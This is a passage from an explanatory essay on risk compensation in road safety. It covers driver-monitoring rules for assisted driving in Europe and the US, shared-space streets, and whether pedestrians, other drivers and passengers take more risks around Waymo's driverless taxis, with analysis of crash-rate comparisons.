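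Carmakers can also remove a risky option. In September 2026 the European Transport Safety Council asked EU countries to reject two speed functions in Tesla's system, including one that lets it drive faster than the speed limit (ETSC (2026)). A Swedish transport authority had already recommended voting against the system unless Tesla stopped it from exceeding the limit. This option saves drivers a little time but puts much of the added risk on pedestrians and cyclists, so the case for forbidding it is stronger than if drivers endangered only themselves.

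### Rules in Europe and the United States

UN Regulation 171, which came into force in September 2024, sets minimum requirements for driver-assistance systems sold in countries that apply it. The original version requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and requires systems to monitor whether they are looking at the road, with an alarm after five seconds (ERTICO's *New UN regulation paves the way*). If the driver does not respond to the warnings, the car must stop. According to the regulation's introduction, drivers are likely to supervise a system less as it improves.

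| | IIHS, for top marks | Euro NCAP | UN Regulation 171, original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to a driver who looks away | Within 10 seconds | After 3 to 4 seconds, or somewhat longer with the assistance on | After 5 seconds |
| If the driver still does not respond | Slow down, call for help and lock the driver out | Slow to a crawl or stop | Stop |
| Legal force | None | None, but affects the car's star rating | Condition for approval |

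The UN rules are becoming stricter about monitoring drivers while allowing more automation. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed amendments that would let cars overtake without asking the driver, whose hands could be off the wheel only on motorways (ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026)). China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the existing version was safe enough. The chair of the group drafting the amendments did not answer the question, replying that they added new uses and were not meant to correct safety problems. Norway welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the new systems would come too close to full automation (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026)). Hands-free driving also makes monitoring more dependent on the camera, because the wheel sensor can't detect whether a driver is attentive when their hands are off the wheel.

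Euro NCAP addresses the danger of very capable systems with what it calls the balance principle. It scores a car out of 100 for the assistance it provides and out of 100 for how it keeps the driver engaged, then counts only the lower score. A car with 90 for assistance and 60 for engagement gets 60. Raising its assistance score to 100 would not change that result, but doing more to keep the driver engaged could raise it to 90. This gives carmakers a reason to improve driver engagement along with automation, although Euro NCAP bases the points on its judgement of what keeps drivers engaged, not on measured crash rates.

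This grading used to be easy to ignore because it is separate from the advertised star rating. Since January 2026, however, a car with partial automation has needed at least half marks for both driver monitoring and shared steering to earn any monitoring points towards its stars. The points available for monitoring have also risen from 2 to 25 (Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings*).

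Approval in Europe can still be a long political process. The Netherlands approved Tesla's assisted driving system in April 2026, and nearly a dozen countries followed. A vote on EU-wide approval may take place on 15 December, and France has said it will vote in favour (Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026)).

In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars and can sell them without a regulator's approval. NHTSA mostly acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. This lets useful systems reach drivers sooner, but the public may discover weak monitoring through crashes. American carmakers have less to gain from better safeguards than carmakers in Europe as long as IIHS leaves its safeguard ratings out of its awards.

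### Making danger felt

If people are careless because they feel safe, making them feel less safe should help. The best-known proposal is Tullock's spike, a spike on the steering wheel named after the economist Gordon Tullock. It is essentially the same as the spear proposed by another economist, Alchian. Both men meant the idea as a thought experiment.

A spike on the steering wheel, pointed at the driver's chest, would almost certainly make people drive more carefully, but drivers would benefit only if crashes became extremely rare. Suppose that one in 200 drivers in a recorded crash now dies, and that the spike would kill one in five. Crashes would then have to fall by 97.5% to keep the number of drivers killed the same. Drivers could not prevent that many, because other people cause a large share of the crashes they are in. A careful driver waiting at a red light could die because someone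 ran into the back of the car. Pedestrians and cyclists would benefit most, since the drivers around them would be slower and more attentive, and they would face no spike themselves.

Shared-space streets apply a milder form of the same idea. The Dutch traffic engineer Hans Monderman removed traffic lights, signs and kerbs from streets and junctions, most famously in Drachten. Drivers who could no longer rely on a green light had to slow down and look at the people around them. Herms's finding that pedestrians were at greater risk on painted crossings fits this reasoning.

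It is hard to tell how much of the benefit of shared streets comes from drivers' uncertainty. Engineers usually rebuild the whole junction at the same time, and in Drachten they added a roundabout, which tends to reduce serious crashes anyway. Swedish drivers lost their extra caution within a couple of years of switching to the other side of the road, so a shared street needs several years of crash records to show that it works. The records should also include how many people walk there, because casualties will fall if nervous pedestrians stay away. Blind people are worst affected, as they use kerbs and crossings to find their way and cannot make eye contact with drivers. In 2018 the British government asked councils to pause new schemes without kerbs, largely for this reason.

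A partially automated car can startle an inattentive driver without creating much danger. Nissan's hands-on system pulses the brakes after about 21 seconds of inattention. Carmakers could also let new owners experience a failure in a simulator. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues cite research in which people who never encountered a system's limits quickly came to overestimate it, while those who did encounter them were no less willing to use it.

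Staging a failure on a public road would be much harder to defend, because a real failure could cause a crash and a fake alarm would deceive the driver. Drivers who discovered that some alarms were fake might also ignore a real one.

### Protection nobody notices

The opposite approach is to protect drivers without giving them anything to respond to, as the steel beams hidden in car doors do. Euro NCAP now rewards a version of this in which the car warns or brakes at least 0.2 seconds earlier if a camera detects that the driver has looked away. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 5.6 metres in that time. The driver notices nothing unless a crash threatens, so there is little reason to expect much risk compensation.

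Lane-keeping support similarly becomes less sensitive, or stays silent, when the driver is watching the road, which gives attentive drivers fewer reasons to switch it off. But it also helps most when the driver looks away. Drivers who notice this may decide that a long glance at a phone is now safer. They can notice lane keeping more easily than braking that starts a fraction of a second earlier.

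Hidden protection has drawbacks even when it works. Buyers are unlikely to pay for something they do not know about, so regulators or rating programmes have to require it. A driver may also fail to notice when it breaks. Carmakers can keep it inconspicuous without lying by describing it fully in the handbook but leaving it out of advertisements and off the dashboard. Drivers could then look up what the car does without being constantly reminded that it is protecting them.

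Hiding a safety feature from drivers will not work for partial automation, because they cannot supervise a system without knowing when it is on and what it can do. Euro NCAP gives 20 points for a display that always shows how much help the car is giving, twice as many as it gives for a good system name. Hiding that information could make drivers think the car is steering when it is not.

A carmaker that described its system as worse than it is, to keep drivers on guard, would be dishonest and could put off people who would benefit from the help, such as older drivers. The tactic would also probably stop working within weeks, as owners saw the car handle situations the carmaker had said it could not, and they might then disbelieve the warnings that were true.

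## Driverless taxis and the people around them

A driverless taxi has no driver who could cause a crash by looking at a phone or relying on good brakes. In most of the earlier cases, researchers measured the carelessness of the person who felt protected, but here the people who might take less care are mostly outside the car. Pedestrians and cyclists may expect the taxi to stop for them, and other drivers may expect it to brake when they cut in, much as some drivers may pass a helmeted cyclist more closely. Passengers could also leave their seat belts off.

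### How Waymo's crash rate compares

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, publishes how far its cars travel without a human driver. Its competitors publish little or nothing, so nearly all the evidence on crash rates is about Waymo.

Waymo's cars are hard to compare with human drivers because companies had to report even tiny scrapes to the government, while people leave around half of all crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). To address this in *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study behind that summary, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' reports and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases in which the automation was off, which left 736 crashes. They then asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors.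 They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no human driver.

In its own comparison, Waymo counted only crashes that injured someone, including minor ones. It raised the human drivers' crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people do not report, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
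|---|---|---|
| Driverless distance | 50 million miles, to December 2024 | 271 million miles, to June 2026 |
| Crashes counted | Those a person would probably report to the police | Those that injured anyone |
| Waymo's crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 0.67 |
| Human drivers' crashes per million miles | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Difference | 68% lower | 82% lower |

The two results differ mainly because they count different crashes. For injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The match is partly luck, because the injury rates in Waymo's analysis are more than twice as high for both its own cars and human drivers. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure would fall to about 74%. That would understate the reduction, because the count for Waymo's cars would still include minor injuries that most people would never report.

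The choice of streets matters even more. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues compared Waymos, which mostly drove in the city, with human drivers across a much wider area that includes Oakland. They found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for the human drivers, while Waymo's own figure for human drivers is 6.71. Unreported crashes explain only a small part of this gap. Comparing cars on similar streets is fairer, but the result then depends on Waymo's model of where crashes happen.

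Both comparisons avoid one weakness of Tesla's figures, because no driver takes over when the road gets difficult. But the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or speeding. Eric Teoh told Claims Journal that Waymos do not get drunk or distracted and, as far as IIHS knows, do not speed. The results therefore do not show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes, but human drivers would have been in only about one over the same distance, so the results also tell us little about deaths.

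Neither comparison covers freeways. Waymo's driverless cars did not use them in the years Teoh and colleagues studied, and Waymo's own analysis is limited to ordinary streets. In the IIHS data, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways, so a large part of everyday driving remains untested.

### The pedestrian's game of chicken

Adam Millard-Ball, of the University of California, Santa Cruz, predicted that pedestrians would take advantage of cars that always stop. He made the argument in a journal article and summarised it in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A pedestrian and a driver at a crossing without lights play a similar game, because each wants the other to give way and neither wants a collision.

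The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the game. Either side loses 5 points by waiting, and the pedestrian loses far more in a collision than the person in the car does.

| | Car stops | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian 0, car −5 | Pedestrian −10,000, car −1,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian −5, car −5 | Pedestrian −5, car 0 |

Pedestrians would step out if they knew a car would stop, and wait if they knew it would not. With a human driver, they cannot be sure. If one driver in 100 fails to stop, a pedestrian who steps out loses 100 points on average, while one who waits loses only 5. Pedestrians therefore usually wait, even where they have the right of way.

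If a driverless car fails to stop once in 100,000 times, a pedestrian who steps out loses only 0.1 points on average, and so should go. With these numbers, stepping out is the better choice whenever the car fails less than once in 2,000 times. A bluff would not make the pedestrian wait, because everyone knows that the car's makers have programmed it to stop.

Millard-Ball expected this to slow driverless cars in dense cities, where people would cross wherever they liked and cyclists would ride in the middle of the lane. Planners could respond by fencing off the pavements or giving more streets to pedestrians.

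Pedestrians in this game are compensating for risk, but they are not making a mistake, because they save time and accept only a tiny danger. The danger grows if they over-trust the car and step out when it is too close to stop. Millard-Ball left this case out by assuming that the car has enough distance to brake.

In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Michieli and Badia (2018) simulated a similar game with a cyclist at a pedestrian crossing. With the payoffs they chose, the cyclist rides out in front of a human driver about 6% of the time and in front of an automated car every time. Collisions still become rarer as automated cars spread, but this follows from the assumption that automated cars always stop. When Michieli and Badia gave cars priority and added a fine for crossing in front of them, the cyclist's best choice was to wait.

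Real driverless cars do not always give way to pedestrians. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post journalist, recorded more than a dozen Waymos that failed to stop as he tried to cross his street in San Francisco, mostly at a marked crossing (Ionescu, 2024, *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*). WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* describes a Waymo that crept forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. Waymo says it wants its cars to be assertive so that they fit in with traffic and are more predictable.

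This assertiveness weakens Millard-Ball's prediction, because a pedestrian who has seen a Waymo drive past without giving way has a reason to wait. It also means that some of the risk compensation can come from the company. If its cars are safer than they need to be, it can program them to give way less often and finish trips sooner, and pedestrians would bear much of the added risk.

The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* points out that the prediction also holds only if pedestrians know which cars are automated. Waymos are easy to recognise from their sensors, but a pedestrian who steps out in front of one may still face a human driver in the next lane.

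### What pedestrians do

*Wait or cross?* (2026) describes an Australian survey by Zhao and colleagues in which 493 people reported a stronger intention to cross in front of automated cars than human-driven ones in risky situations. They also thought crossing in front of automated cars was less dangerous.

Experiments on real streets have given less clear results. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) reviews studies that used cars that only seemed to drive themselves. Habibovic and colleagues found that pedestrians were less comfortable crossing in front of such a car, while Rothenbücher's and Palmeiro's groups found that people crossed much as usual.

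Few of those pedestrians had probably had much experience with driverless cars. In a virtual-reality study, *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023), people's usual crossing habits did not predict how they behaved towards automated cars. Their experiences during the experiment seemed to matter more. If that is right, people who encounter Waymos every day may become bolder over time, as some of the Volvo drivers did within a month.

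Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested the game with a real automated vehicle by asking 27 people to cross its path 20 times each. The vehicle had a small chance of going first, so that pedestrians could not rely on it to yield. When the two were on course to collide, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time. People became more likely to give way as they got closer, as the theory predicts.

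For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the participants had to take very small steps. They behaved as if a collision were only as bad as a three-second delay, which people would not do with a real car at normal speed. The experiment also had no human-driven vehicle for comparison.

The clearest sign of compensation in the experiment involved an operator who sat in the vehicle and could cut its power at any moment. The operator had to do this three times. The pedestrians involved all said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without one. They took more risk because they knew someone would protect them, though there were only three such incidents in 540 crossings.

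### Drivers behind and beside the car

Human drivers seem to leave automated cars less room. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a field experiment in which drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when the other car was automated. The experiment's researchers thought drivers were exploiting the automated car's defensive style. Wen and colleagues found shorter following times behind automated cars in Waymo's recordings, and Rahmati and colleagues found the same with a test vehicle.

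Trust in the car's brakes is only one possible reason for drivers to follow a driverless taxi closely or cut in front of it. A taxi that keeps to the speed limit may hold up impatient drivers, who would follow closely whether or not they felt safe. A cautious car also leaves a large gap in front, which makes cutting in easier even for drivers who have not noticed that it is automated.

If drivers follow Waymos too closely, they should rear-end them more often. Cars with anti-lock brakes or automatic emergency braking were rear-ended more often than other cars, but Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos were rear-ended 40% less often than human drivers. That estimate is based on only 13 such crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher.

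In Waymo's larger data set, rear-end crashes with injuries, whichever car was in front, were 48% less common than expected, compared with 96% for crashes between vehicles at junctions. Other drivers following the taxis closely could be part of the reason for the smaller reduction. Another could be that even a perfect driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind while waiting at a red light.

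### Passengers

Some Waymo passengers do not wear seat belts. Of the 64 crashed cars in the IIHS study, 33 had people in them, and in five of those 33 (15%, with a margin of error from about 5% to 32%) at least one person was unbelted. Without a comparable figure for ordinary taxis, where many people also ride unbelted in the back, this is not evidence of risk compensation.

Waymo requires passengers to wear a seat belt throughout the trip. According to riders quoted in InsideEVs' *‘They Stopped the Music’*, the car beeps at anyone who forgets, then an employee calls, and finally the car pulls over. One rider found belts already fastened and suspected that earlier passengers had sat on them. People who do this want to avoid the belt or the beeping, but they don't necessarily think the car is especially safe.

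Seat belts still matter in a car that rarely crashes, because another driver can hit it. In *advancing vision zero* (2025), Waymo projects that full belt use and the newest vehicles would together cut serious injuries by 75% compared with today's ride-hailing services.

Passengers also relax in other ways. Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* and found that riders treated the cars as semi-private spaces. Some thought the cars safer than human drivers, while others were anxious about having less control. In Austin, emergency services received 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there (Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*). Most of these passengers did not need hospital care. Sleeping passengers waste ambulance crews' time, but they do not make a crash more likely, as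 a sleeping Tesla driver would.

### Does the crash record include compensation?

People are showing risk compensation if they take less care around a driverless car because they feel safer near it. The crash record already includes much of the resulting harm, because both analyses count crashes regardless of fault. If a pedestrian steps in front of a Waymo because they trust it to stop, and it injures them, the crash counts against Waymo.

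The fall in crashes limits how much of the benefit compensation can have cancelled. The engineering effect cannot exceed 100%, because a car cannot prevent more crashes than would have happened without it. If injury crashes fell by 82%, f in Evans's formula cannot be below −0.18, so changed behaviour has cancelled at most 18% of the benefit. For pedestrians, Waymo counted 7 injury crashes and estimated that human drivers would have had about 93, so the limit is about 7%. These limits are only as reliable as Waymo's estimate of the human rate. The IIHS figure of 68%, which covers a wider range of crashes, gives a limit of 32%.

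The record does not include every crash that compensation might cause. Waymo counts only collisions in which something touched its car, so it would leave out a crash in which a driver swerved around a stopped Waymo and hit a cyclist. Pedestrians who have got used to Waymos might also step out in front of a human driver who does not stop. That crash would count against human drivers and make Waymo look better. Such effects would be hard to detect yet, because in the IIHS study Waymos drove only about one mile for every 4,400 that people drove in the same areas.

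Crash rates per mile also don't account for any increase in traffic, which Teoh and colleagues warn could reduce or reverse the benefit. Almost half of the crashed Waymos in their study were empty. If half of all Waymo's miles are also driven empty, its cars drive two miles for every mile with a passenger. Crashes per passenger-carrying mile would be 36% lower than for private cars, rather than 68%. Human taxi drivers also cover many miles without a passenger, so a comparison with them would favour Waymo more.

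Researchers could look for compensation directly by filming the same crossings for several years as driverless cars become more common, and comparing the gaps that pedestrians accept in front of Waymos and other cars. If people began to accept shorter gaps in front of human drivers as well, the harm would show up in a city's total pedestrian casualties, not in Waymo's own record.
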